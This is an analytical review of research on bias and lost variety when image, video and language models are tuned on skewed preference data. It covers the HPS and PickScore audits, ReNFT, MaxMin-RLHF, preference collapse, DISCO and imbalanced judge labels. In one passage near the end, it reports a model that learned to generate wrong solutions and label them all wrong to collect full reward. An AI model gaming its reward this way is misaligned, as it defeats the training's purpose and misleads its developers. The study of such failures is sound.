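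The gender comparison used pairs with a man in one image and a woman in the other. In HPDv2, the man's image won more often for 18 of the 26 verbs that had such pairs. In Pick-a-Pic, the woman's image won more often for 11 of 18 verbs. The Pick-a-Pic result is very weak evidence of a preference, because coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 48% of the time. They would produce one at least as uneven as HPDv2's about 8% of the time. Counting verbs also ignores how many pairs each verb had and how large the lead was.

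For ethnicity, the paper reports a "strong preference" for White people, at 43.3% in HPDv2 and 40.1% in Pick-a-Pic, compared with 1.4% and 0.2% for Southeast Asian people. These figures appear to be each group's share of the winning images, not how often its images won. If 43% of the images showed White people and those images won exactly half of their comparisons, White people would still make up 43% of the winners. The figures therefore show that the datasets are imbalanced, but not that annotators preferred White people.

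### The reward models

HPSv2.0 was trained on HPDv2, PickScore on Pick-a-Pic, and HPSv2.1 on a newer, unreleased version of HPDv2. All three started from CLIP. To compare them, Cai and colleagues used the image generator FLUX to make 100 images per prompt, showing men and women from each ethnic group doing each activity. They then scored the images against a prompt that left out the person's gender.

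HPSv2.0 scored men 0.60 standard deviations higher than women on average, while CLIP scored women 0.07 higher. Training on HPDv2 evidently introduced a bias toward men. HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored women higher by 0.10 and 0.12, but neither differs significantly from CLIP. Cai and colleagues say these models follow their training data, but PickScore could have kept the slight bias toward women it started with.

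None of the three reward models scored images of White people highest, although White people are the largest group in both datasets. CLIP did score them highest, and HPSv2.0 scored them lowest. This is possible because a Bradley-Terry reward depends on how often a group's images win comparisons, not on how often they appear.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *Bias at the End of the Score*. They scored sets of images that differed mainly in the subject's race and gender. A reward model from the HPS series ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for prompts with words such as "dishonest".

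They also tested how optimising for the reward changes generated images. They started from random inputs that made an image generator draw, for example, an Asian doctor when the prompt asked only for a doctor, then adjusted those inputs to raise the score. With HPS, a classifier labelled 89.2% of the images of non-White people as White after the adjustment. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward, another preference model, and 36.2% for CLIP. When they lowered the score instead, non-White people mostly stayed non-White, so the generators' own biases can't easily explain the change.

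The two teams used different images and prompts, and neither tested which difference reversed the ranking. Cai and colleagues scored everyday scenes from a single generator, FLUX, so a group's average score may depend on how well FLUX renders that group. Abdel Magid and colleagues got consistent results across three image collections, including close-up faces. Their ranking has broader support, but a single benchmark can't establish how a reward model scores images of an ethnic group in general.

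### The tuned videos

Cai and colleagues next tuned a faster version of the video model VideoCrafter-2 with each reward model, using the same procedure and 200 training steps each time.

| Reward used for tuning | Score gap, men minus women | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |

HPSv2.0 is the clearest case of a preference carrying over from the training data to the reward model and then to the video model. Annotators preferred images of men more often for most verbs in its training data, the reward model scored men higher, and tuning with it increased the video model's male majority. Tuning with HPSv2.1 or PickScore greatly reduced that majority. The resulting balance may not be stable, though, because a frozen reward model keeps pushing the generator in the same direction however many women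 it already produces.

The size of the HPSv2.1 effect is hard to explain from its gender gap, which is about the same as CLIP's. HPSv2.1 may also be rewarding a feature that generators tend to draw with women, possibly attractiveness. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 40 facial attributes one at a time. Scores from HPSv2.1 and PickScore rose most consistently with attractiveness, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.64, while CLIP showed no such pattern. When the researchers tuned one image generator with HPSv2.1 and another with PickScore, the faces became younger and more often female. The same thing could have happened in the videos, but Cai and colleagues didn't measure attractiveness.

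The published video model T2V-Turbo-V1 is VideoCrafter-2 tuned with HPSv2.1 and two other models, and the share of men rose from 88% to 92% after tuning. HPSv2.1 alone lowered the share of men in nearly the same base model. In InstructVideo, another published model, the share went from 74% to 76% after tuning with HPSv2.0, a change small enough to be chance. So the choice of preference model isn't enough to predict how tuning will change the share of men.

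For the ethnicity scores, the paper defines an even share as one-seventh, but the reported scores add up only if an even share is one divided by the number of groups that appeared. A model that drops several groups therefore gets a lower score for White people without showing fewer of them. Converting the scores back to counts gives the following results for the 420 videos whose prompts described the subject only as "a person".

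| Reward used for tuning | White | Middle Eastern | Black | East Asian | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 374 | 34 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| HPSv2.0 | 364 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HPSv2.1 | 390 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PickScore | 371 | 36 | 8 | 2 | 3 |

No model produced anyone labelled Indian or Southeast Asian. The paper reports a large drop in White overrepresentation with HPSv2.0, from 0.64 to 0.37, but the share of White people only fell from 89% to 87%, and with HPSv2.1 it rose to 93%. PickScore left the overall mix almost unchanged, although Cai and colleagues call its output the most equitable.

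Most of the ethnic imbalance therefore predates the use of any reward model. Tuning with either version of HPS removed the few Black and East Asian people from the videos, which looks like the loss of a rare class. But the counts are very small, figures in the paper's appendix differ from them by a few videos, and the automatic labels differed from people's judgments on about one video in six.

Tuning with HPSv2.1 also raised the share of videos with the same ethnicity label in every frame from 57% to 83%. Cai and colleagues point out that steadier videos make a stereotyped portrayal look more natural. Steadier faces may also produce fewer stray labels, so some of the apparent drop in minority videos might come from videos that were ambiguous before tuning.

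### Changing only the winner

The audit can't show which property of the preference data caused these changes. HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic differ in their images, prompts and annotators, and the data behind HPSv2.1 are unavailable. An experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by changing only which image is labeled as preferred.

Cai and colleagues paired each FLUX image of a man with every image of a woman from the same ethnic group doing the same thing. With 42 verbs, seven groups and 100 images of each gender per verb and group, this gave 2.94 million pairs. One dataset labeled the man's image as preferred in every pair, and the other labeled the woman's. Both datasets also included 537,660 pairs of images without faces from HPDv2. The team trained a reward model on each dataset, again starting from CLIP, and used it to tune the same video model.

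The man-preferred reward model scored men 1.53 standard deviations higher than women, and the woman-preferred one scored women 0.74 higher than men. Tuning with the first raised the share of men in the videos from 90% to 98%, and tuning with the second lowered it from 90% to 65%. The two shifts were about the same size in terms of odds, each changing the odds of a man by a factor of roughly five. Each shift had the same direction in all seven ethnic groups.

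Men and women were equally common in both datasets, so frequency can't explain the difference. The images, prompts and training procedure were also the same, which makes the experiment much stronger causal evidence than the audit. The paper reports only one tuned video model per reward, but random variation between training runs is unlikely to produce a 33-point difference in the expected direction.

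However, the labels were far more extreme than real preferences, since no group of annotators would choose the man every time. The experiment shows that changing the winner can change who appears in a video, but not that the mild lean in HPDv2 was enough to do so. It also tested only gender, with equal numbers of men and women, so it doesn't show what happens to a group with very few comparisons.

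The woman-preferred reward model had a much larger gender gap than HPSv2.1 but left a higher share of men in the videos (65% compared with 61%). This is another reason to suspect that HPSv2.1 raised the share of women partly through some other feature.

### Appearing often and winning often

A group can be at a disadvantage in preference data because it rarely appears or because people rarely prefer images of it. These problems have different effects and need different remedies.

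Suppose a group appears in 100 comparisons. If it wins 50, an ideal reward model gives it the same reward as its opponents. If it wins only 30, its reward is lower than theirs by log(70/30), or 0.85. Tuning with a KL penalty of β = 1 then multiplies the group's odds of appearing by 0.43, so a group that made up 1.2% of the output before tuning falls to about 0.5%, and with β = 0.1 it almost disappears.

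The reward is likely to be less accurate for rare groups. Southeast Asian people make up 0.2% of the Pick-a-Pic sample, or about 30 comparisons. With so few comparisons, a group with a true win rate of 50% could easily win anywhere from 32% to 68% of them by chance. At β = 1, the ends of that range would roughly halve or double the group's odds of appearing. This is only a rough guide because a real reward model also learns from other groups, but the error in the reward can go in either direction.

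Balancing how often groups appear would therefore make the rewards for rare groups more accurate, but only if developers collect new comparisons, because repeating the same 30 would give the reward model no new information. Neither approach would help a group that loses because annotators like its images less.

Balancing the win rates would remove the difference in reward, so at the KL-penalised optimum, tuning would leave each group's share unchanged. The video model would still produce 90% men. A neutral reward would therefore preserve the existing imbalance, whereas Cai and colleagues argue that it would reinforce it. To get an even split at β = 1, the woman's image would have to win about 90% of the comparisons. Cai and colleagues suggest searching for a suitable mixture of man-preferred and woman-preferred pairs, but they didn't train a reward model on one.

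Forcing equal win rates can reward badly drawn images. If a generator draws Southeast Asian faces badly, annotators should mark those images down, and equalizing the win rates would cancel that legitimate penalty. The comparisons need images of similar quality to distinguish annotator bias from poor drawing.

Mannering and colleagues used real photographs to test how attractiveness affects people's image rankings. They told 47 participants that every face was AI-generated, although half were photos of real people. Participants tended to give the higher rank to whichever real face they found more attractive, even when the instructions asked about image quality. The effect was stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference, so clearer instructions could reduce this kind of bias before it enters the data.

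The same team also tried correcting the scores afterwards by subtracting an amount that depends on how attractive a face is. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 images scored by HPSv3, a later HPS model, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and score from 0.33 to 0.09. They didn't tune a generator on the corrected scores, so it's unclear whether doing so would still lead to the same faces in some other way.

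### Repairing lost variety

Tuning can also make a generator produce nearly the same picture every time for a given prompt. Bao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *ReNFT*, try to repair image generators with this problem without changing the reward. They assume that tuning makes the missing kinds of image unlikely but doesn't erase the generator's ability to draw them.

Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward narrowed its output so much that even an empty prompt mostly produced warm-toned, highly detailed portraits of women. The tuning used DiffusionNFT, a fast method that pulls the generator toward its high-scoring images and away from its low-scoring ones.

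ReNFT uses those empty-prompt images to find what the tuned generator adds without being asked. It first selects the training prompts that least resemble them, because the unwanted habits should be easiest to detect there. For each selected prompt, it makes two images from the same random noise:

- In the first, the original generator performs one of every three noise-removal steps, which steers the image toward possibilities that tuning suppressed.
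- In the second, the tuned generator performs one of every three steps without the prompt, which brings out its habits.

The tuned generator performs the remaining steps normally. The reward model then scores both images, and training moves the generator toward the winner and away from the loser. Under PickScore, at least half of the winners must come from the first route. If fewer do, the program swaps the winner and loser in the pairs with the closest scores.

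Bao and colleagues ran 50 steps of this repair and compared the result with a generator given 50 more steps of ordinary tuning. They measured variety as the average distance between images from the same prompt, according to DreamSim, a learned measure of visual similarity. They repeated the experiment with GenEval, a reward that uses fixed rules to check the number, colour and position of objects.

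| | PickScore: reward | PickScore: variety | GenEval: reward | GenEval: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 21.73 | 0.242 | 0.654 | 0.339 |
| After tuning | 23.51 | 0.119 | 0.946 | 0.149 |
| After repair | 23.26 | 0.189 | 0.937 | 0.231 |

The repaired generator produced 58.8% more variety than the tuned generator on PickScore and 55.0% more on GenEval, while keeping 98.9% and 99.0% of the reward. The reward percentages understate the loss of reward, because the original generator already had 92% of the tuned PickScore reward. The repair kept about 86% of the reward gained from tuning on PickScore and 97% on GenEval. It recovered 57% and 43% of the variety lost in tuning, though these figures are rough because the original generator used stronger guidance.

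The repair works only if it overrides PickScore's rankings. At first, the image made with the original generator's help won 84% of the comparisons, but by about step 20 it won fewer than half. Variety peaked around step 35, then began to fall as the generator returned to its earlier behaviour. The reward still scores the narrow range of images higher, so further tuning would probably undo the repair.

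The GenEval result also shows that a generator can lose variety without a learned reward. For prompts that asked for a specific number of objects, the tuned generator settled on plain white backgrounds, which make objects easy to count. Class imbalance in a reward model's training data can't have caused that, because GenEval's rules didn't come from preference data.

### Variety and rare classes

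Variety can increase without rare classes returning. Bao and colleagues generated 12 images for each of 100 prompts and averaged the distances between them, but they didn't count who or what appeared. A set could score much higher because its backgrounds, poses and colours vary more, even if every person in it belongs to the same ethnic group.

The measure is also insensitive to rare classes. If a class makes up a share w of the images, only 2w(1 − w) of the pairs include exactly one image from it. For a 1% class, that is about 2% of pairs. Losing the class would barely change the average, and even without that loss, a set of 12 images would include none from the class 89% of the time.

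The example images suggest that some kinds of subject came back after repair: images generated from an empty prompt showed more varied subjects and settings in place of the repeated portraits. Researchers could test whether this extends to rare groups by labeling the people in a large sample of images from the original, tuned and repaired generators, as Cai and colleagues did for video.

Even a complete repair of this kind would only restore what the original generator tended to produce. Before tuning, Cai and colleagues' video model generated no one labelled Indian or Southeast Asian in 420 videos, so the repair wouldn't make those groups appear.

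## Language models tuned on skewed preferences and labels

When annotators disagree about which of two answers is better, a reward model combines their choices into a single score for each answer. The less popular answer can then disappear during tuning, even if both answers appeared in every comparison. Pooling different people's choices causes some of this loss, but how often the language model gave each answer before tuning can matter just as much. An answer that was rare before tuning can stay rare even if most annotators prefer it.

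### From votes to a score

The Bradley-Terry model (1952) converts the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. Developers train the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) to the loss, where σ is the logistic function.

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answer A and 20% prefer answer B. If d is A's lead in reward, the average loss is

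−0.8 log σ(d) − 0.2 log σ(−d).

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.8, so d = log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39. The value of d would be the same if every annotator chose A 80% of the time, so the fitted model can't show whether a distinct group consistently wants B.

A generator tuned only to maximise this reward will always answer A. Even with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, a generator that starts by giving each answer half the time ends up answering B only about once in a million times. Without the penalty, a 51/49 split is enough to make the generator always answer A, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for tuning against a reward model.)

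### Two groups and one reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, analysed how pooling affects each group of annotators. With unlimited data, the pooled reward model reproduces the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share η of the annotators. They prove that its parameters differ from the ones that would suit a particular group by at least

ε(1 − η) / (4D),

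where ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are and D limits the size of the features that the reward model uses. In the 80/20 example, this minimum error is four times as large for the minority as for the majority. A second theorem extends the result to the tuned generator. It gives a minimum shortfall between what a group gets and the best it could have had, which grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive, or as the KL penalty becomes weaker.

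What Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result is less surprising than the name suggests. If two groups want opposite answers to the same question, no single generator can fully satisfy both, however many reward models its developers use.

Their first experiment is more informative because one review could satisfy both groups. They tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. In the simulated preference data, 80% of the annotators wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while 20% wanted short reviews and didn't care about sentiment. After being tuned with a single reward learned from the pooled preferences, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

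An ideal pooled reward would still favour short reviews, but only weakly. Between two equally positive reviews, the minority would choose the shorter one and the majority would choose at random, so the shorter one would win 60% of the time, a reward difference of 0.41. Between two reviews of equal length, the more positive one would win 90% of the time, a difference of 2.20. The generator may have written long reviews because they leave more room for praise.

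In a larger experiment, the team used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences and varied the ratio between the groups. They tested how often the pooled reward model agreed with each group. The last column, calculated from their results, shows accuracy on a test set with the same mix of annotators as the training data.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy on the training mix |
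|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Most of the minority's loss had already occurred at a 2:1 ratio. We would expect this if the reward model mainly learns which answer wins each dispute, because a two-thirds majority wins them all. At 10:1, the model's choices matched the minority's preferences less often than random guessing would, yet a developer who tested it on the same mix of annotators would see slightly better accuracy than with balanced groups.

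### Learning a reward for each group

As a remedy, *MaxMin-RLHF* uses several reward models. It assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts that person's choices, refits each model on its own annotators, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It then tunes the generator in steps, each time raising the reward of the group whose reward is currently lowest.

With the film reviews, this produced text that was both positive and short. In the larger experiment, the team used the method to tune Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on three pairs of groups. GPT-4 then compared the tuned model's answers with the original model's, judging them by each group's preferences. These are averages over the three pairs:

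| Training | Win rate for the majority | Win rate for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, groups at 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Pooled reward, groups at 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| MaxMin | 56.6% | 57.2% |

Chakraborty and colleagues describe training the separate reward models on 30 users from each group, so the 1:1 row is the fairest comparison for MaxMin. MaxMin's win rate for the minority was about four percentage points higher than in that row and almost twelve points higher than in the 10:1 row. Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts, so a four-point difference is very uncertain. The program sorted all the users correctly in these balanced data, but a minority that supplies one annotator in eleven could be harder to find.

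The method also has to compare rewards between groups, but the Bradley-Terry model doesn't put them on a common scale. Adding 5 to every score from one group's reward model changes none of its predictions, but it could change which group looks worst off. Developers therefore have to choose a common zero point, and that choice affects which groups the generator serves.

Recruiting equal numbers from both groups is simpler. If the groups want opposite answers, the pooled reward then gives A and B the same score. But a generator that answered A almost every time before tuning may continue to do so, because a KL penalty also keeps its outputs close to those it gave before tuning.

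### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues studied this effect in May 2024. They assume that the reward model is perfect, so the effect doesn't come from limited data or annotation errors. At β = 1, the odds that the tuned generator answers A are its original odds multiplied by the odds that annotators prefer A. The output matches the annotators' preferences only if the generator originally gave both answers equally often.

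Suppose the original generator outputs A 99% of the time, but 80% of annotators prefer B. Because B started out so rare, tuning at β = 1 only lowers the odds of A from 99 to 1 to about 25 to 1, and the generator still outputs A 96% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a minority preference has almost no effect on the tuned model because the original model strongly favoured one answer. They show that replacing the KL penalty with other measures in the same family, the f-divergences, doesn't remove the problem. Stopping training early reduces it but leaves the biased target in place.

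To see how common such extreme starting points are, they generated two answers to each prompt with two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The original model often assigned one answer a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suggest that length may be responsible, since a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks as the text gets longer.

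That makes the measurement a poor way to detect lost opinions. A long answer recommending tea may be thousands of times less probable than a short one recommending coffee, but there may be thousands of other answers that recommend tea. To find out whether the model recommends tea too rarely, researchers would have to add up the probabilities of all the answers that recommend it, or count recommendations in a large sample.

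### Matching the annotators' split

The remedy from Xiao and colleagues replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety. The generator π then maximises

E_π[r(x) − log π(x)].

The average of the bonus −log π(x) is the entropy of the output, which is higher when the generator spreads its probability over more answers. With this bonus added to the reward r(x), the optimal π(x) is proportional to exp(r(x)). If A's reward exceeds B's by log 4, the optimal generator therefore produces A 80% of the time and B 20%, regardless of its earlier behavior. Xiao and colleagues prove that this is the only bonus or penalty of its kind that always matches the annotators' split, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum.

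The bonus also rewards the generator for spreading probability over meaningless text. With the bonus, OPT-1.3B stopped writing readable sentences, and its perplexity, which is usually low for fluent text, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary tuning. The team therefore limited the bonus to answers to which the original model assigned reasonably high probability and kept a KL penalty for the rest.

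The measure of success was the divergence between the generator's preferences within pairs of answers and the reward model's. For Llama-2-7B, the divergence fell from 2.23 with ordinary tuning to 1.57 with the new method, and for OPT-1.3B it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. These are real improvements, but 1.57 is still far from a match. A generator would score 1.57 if it were always certain of an answer that the reward model gave only a 21% chance of winning. One side effect was that, in one setting, the new method nearly doubled the average length of Llama's answers.

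The test also compares the generator with the reward model rather than with people. If the reward model misrepresents a small group's preferences, a generator that matches it more closely will reproduce the mistake.

### When equal rewards leave a rare answer rare

At the KL-penalised optimum, two answers with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio for any penalty weight β above zero, so a 99/1 split stays at 99/1. Without the penalty, the split depends on the details of the training run.

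For the answers to be equally common, B's reward has to exceed A's by β log 99, or about 4.6β. B would therefore have to win 99% of its comparisons with A at β = 1, but only 61% at β = 0.1. A weak penalty makes it easier for tuning to make a rare answer more common if people like it, or to remove it if they don't.

The rule about equal rewards holds for individual texts but can fail for classes with the same average reward. Suppose every formal answer scores 0, while half of the casual answers score +1 and half score −1. At β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of a casual answer by about 11,000, because the answers scoring +1 gain far more than those scoring −1 lose. Equal average rewards preserve the class shares only if scores are distributed the same way within both classes.

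*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which first appeared in October 2025, found that the direction of the KL divergence matters less than researchers usually assume. With weak penalties, or with equal rewards for all correct answers, both directions tend to favour a narrow range of outputs, even though measuring from the original generator to the tuned one is supposed to protect variety. The paper's remedy, MARA, defines a target distribution with several modes and trains the generator toward it.

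*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the generator's current probability of producing it. The generator then learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so two answers with equal rewards appear equally often. Developers can still add a KL penalty to keep the generator close to the original model, but they no longer need one to prevent collapse.

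### A preference for familiar text

Annotators may also give rare answers lower rewards just because they are unusual. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They argue from findings in cognitive psychology that people systematically prefer familiar text, and they report evidence of this in preference datasets. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the evidence as showing that annotators tend to favour answers that are more probable under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

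Tuning can greatly amplify a small bias in annotators' preferences. Suppose a generator gives a familiar answer 90% of the time and an equally good but unusual one 10% of the time, and annotators choose the familiar answer in 55% of comparisons. The familiar answer's reward is only 0.20 higher, but at β = 0.1 tuning multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which reduces the unusual answer's share to 1.5%.

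Here, how common a style is in ordinary writing does affect its reward, because it shapes what people are used to reading. Balancing the comparisons wouldn't correct this, because each already contains one familiar answer and one unusual one. More data wouldn't help either, since even a perfectly estimated reward would include the bias.

*Verbalized Sampling* changes the prompt rather than the reward or the tuned model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." A program then picks one joke at random according to the stated probabilities. A collapsed model asked for one joke at a time may keep returning the same one, but a request for five forces it to include others.

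The stated probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking a model for all the answers it could give, and measured how many of the possible answers appeared in the first 100.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for all answers | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Asks for all answers with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| Original Verbalized Sampling prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

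Simple questions with many possible answers are an easier test than creative writing, so this doesn't rule out a larger benefit for jokes or stories. But a developer who wants variety should probably try the simpler request first.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some language models' answers varied more than the target data, not less, depending on the model and dataset. Further training on examples could bring variety closer to the target, whether it started too high or too low.

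### Too many prompts from one subject

Training can also neglect a minority when no learned reward is involved, for example when the imbalance is in the training tasks. In *DISCO Balances the Scales*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on 4,000 prompts, three-quarters of them from a single subject such as mathematics. A fixed rule gave each answer a reward of 1 if it exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer earned the same reward in a rare subject as in a common one.

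The study started from GRPO, a training method that generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A subject with more prompts produces more of these updates. Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 45.8% to 46.4% accuracy after training on the skewed sets, compared with 46.7% after training on a balanced one, so the overall harm was small.

DISCO multiplies each reward by log(1 + 1/p), where p is the subject's share of the prompts. If one subject has 75% of the prompts and three others have about 8.3% each, the largest has nine times as many prompts as any other. The weights reduce this advantage to about three to one. A second weight is larger for difficult prompts, where fewer of the model's sampled answers are correct. If every sampled answer is wrong, the prompt has no effect, because no answer is better than the average.

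The combined method raised average accuracy on Qwen3-0.6B from 36.5% to 40.9%. When most of that model's prompts were general-knowledge questions, its accuracy on classifying film reviews rose from 57.9% to 82.6%. Gains on the other five models were at most 1.7 percentage points, and one model did very slightly worse. Zhou and colleagues also tested the two weights separately on three models:

| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Subject weight only | Difficulty weight only | Both |
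|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 46.17% | 45.91% | 46.05% | 47.80% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.97% | 64.99% | 64.73% | 64.92% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 26.29% | 26.98% | 27.88% | 27.94% |

DISCO's subject weight, which corrects the imbalance, made little difference on its own. For LLaMA, nearly all the improvement came from the weight favouring difficult prompts. Zhou and colleagues attribute DISCO's gains to the combination of both weights, but these results are weak evidence that the imbalance between subjects was the main problem.

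### Too many wrong answers to judge

In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, the imbalance is in the labels. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models both to solve mathematics problems and to judge whether solutions were correct. A judgement earned a reward of 0.7 if it agreed with a check against the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

Let c be the share of solutions that are correct, P₁ the chance that the model accepts a correct solution, and P₂ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. Its expected reward is

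0.7 [cP₁ + (1 − c)P₂].

When the model is unsure, it can become more willing to accept solutions, which raises P₁ and lowers P₂, or less willing, which does the opposite. Yang and colleagues assume that the sum P₁ + P₂ = S stays roughly constant over a few training steps. Substituting S − P₁ for P₂ gives

0.7 [(2c − 1)P₁ + (1 − c)S].

If the fraction of correct solutions, c, is above one half, 2c − 1 is positive and training pushes the model toward answering "correct" when it is unsure; below one half, training pushes it toward "wrong". In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, about 10% of the solutions were correct early in training and 45% late in training, so the pressure was always toward "wrong". When 10% were correct, a model that rejected every solution would get an average reward of 0.63 out of a possible 0.7.

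The weighted reward is 0.35/c for accepting a correct solution and 0.35/(1 − c) for rejecting a wrong one, where c is the fraction of solutions that are correct. At c = 0.1, these rewards are 3.5 and 0.39. The expected reward becomes 0.35(P₁ + P₂), where P₁ is the probability of accepting a correct solution and P₂ is the probability of rejecting a wrong one. The model therefore gains nothing by shifting its uncertain judgements toward acceptance or rejection.

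Yang and colleagues compared the weighted reward with a filter that keeps one correct and one wrong solution per problem. On test sets with equal numbers of each, the model judged 74.9% of solutions correctly after training on unfiltered solutions, 77.4% with the weighted reward and 78.6% with the filter. The filter also discards problems for which the sampled solutions are all correct or all wrong, so part of its advantage may come from avoiding problems that are too easy or too hard. The comparison reports only overall accuracy, which doesn't show directly that the unfiltered model labelled solutions wrong too often.

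Yang and colleagues saw a more extreme imbalance in another experiment, where they trained a model only on its judgements of solutions that it kept generating itself. The model appeared to learn to write wrong solutions and label them all as wrong, which earned the full reward without doing any mathematics. Using a fixed set of solutions avoided this, because the model could no longer change the labels it had to predict.

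### When following the majority is right

A developer may reasonably want a language model to follow the majority. If 80% of annotators choose the right answer to a sum and 20% make a mistake, the model should always give the majority's answer. Xiao and colleagues accept this and recommend matching the annotators' split only for questions of opinion or taste.

Even for questions of taste, a model that gives each answer as often as users prefer it satisfies fewer people than one that always gives the majority's answer. If 80% of users want A, 20% want B, and the model can't tell which kind of user is asking, always answering A satisfies 80% of users, while answering A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time satisfies 68% on average.

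| Output | Majority satisfied | Minority satisfied | All users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 80% A, 20% B | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| 50% A, 50% B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If both groups value their preferred answer equally, helping the worst-off group means choosing the last row, even when the minority is only 1% of users. Accuracy scores can't settle whether that is fairer, because the answer depends on values.

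A deliberate skew can also be useful in a model that judges answers. When Yang and colleagues rewarded a model more for rejecting wrong solutions than for accepting correct ones, the solutions it accepted were more often correct, but it also rejected more correct solutions. That could suit a developer who mainly wants to avoid approving mistakes.

A language model that always outputs the majority's preference fails users who need to know how opinion is divided. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. If the chain uses such a model to estimate demand, the chain can't tell a 51/49 split from a 90/10 one.

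Tuning also fails if the annotators don't resemble the users. A model tuned on a panel that prefers A by 80 to 20 would disappoint most users if 60% of them wanted B. The GPT-2 reviews didn't reflect the minority's preference for short reviews, even though the majority didn't mind whether a review was short.
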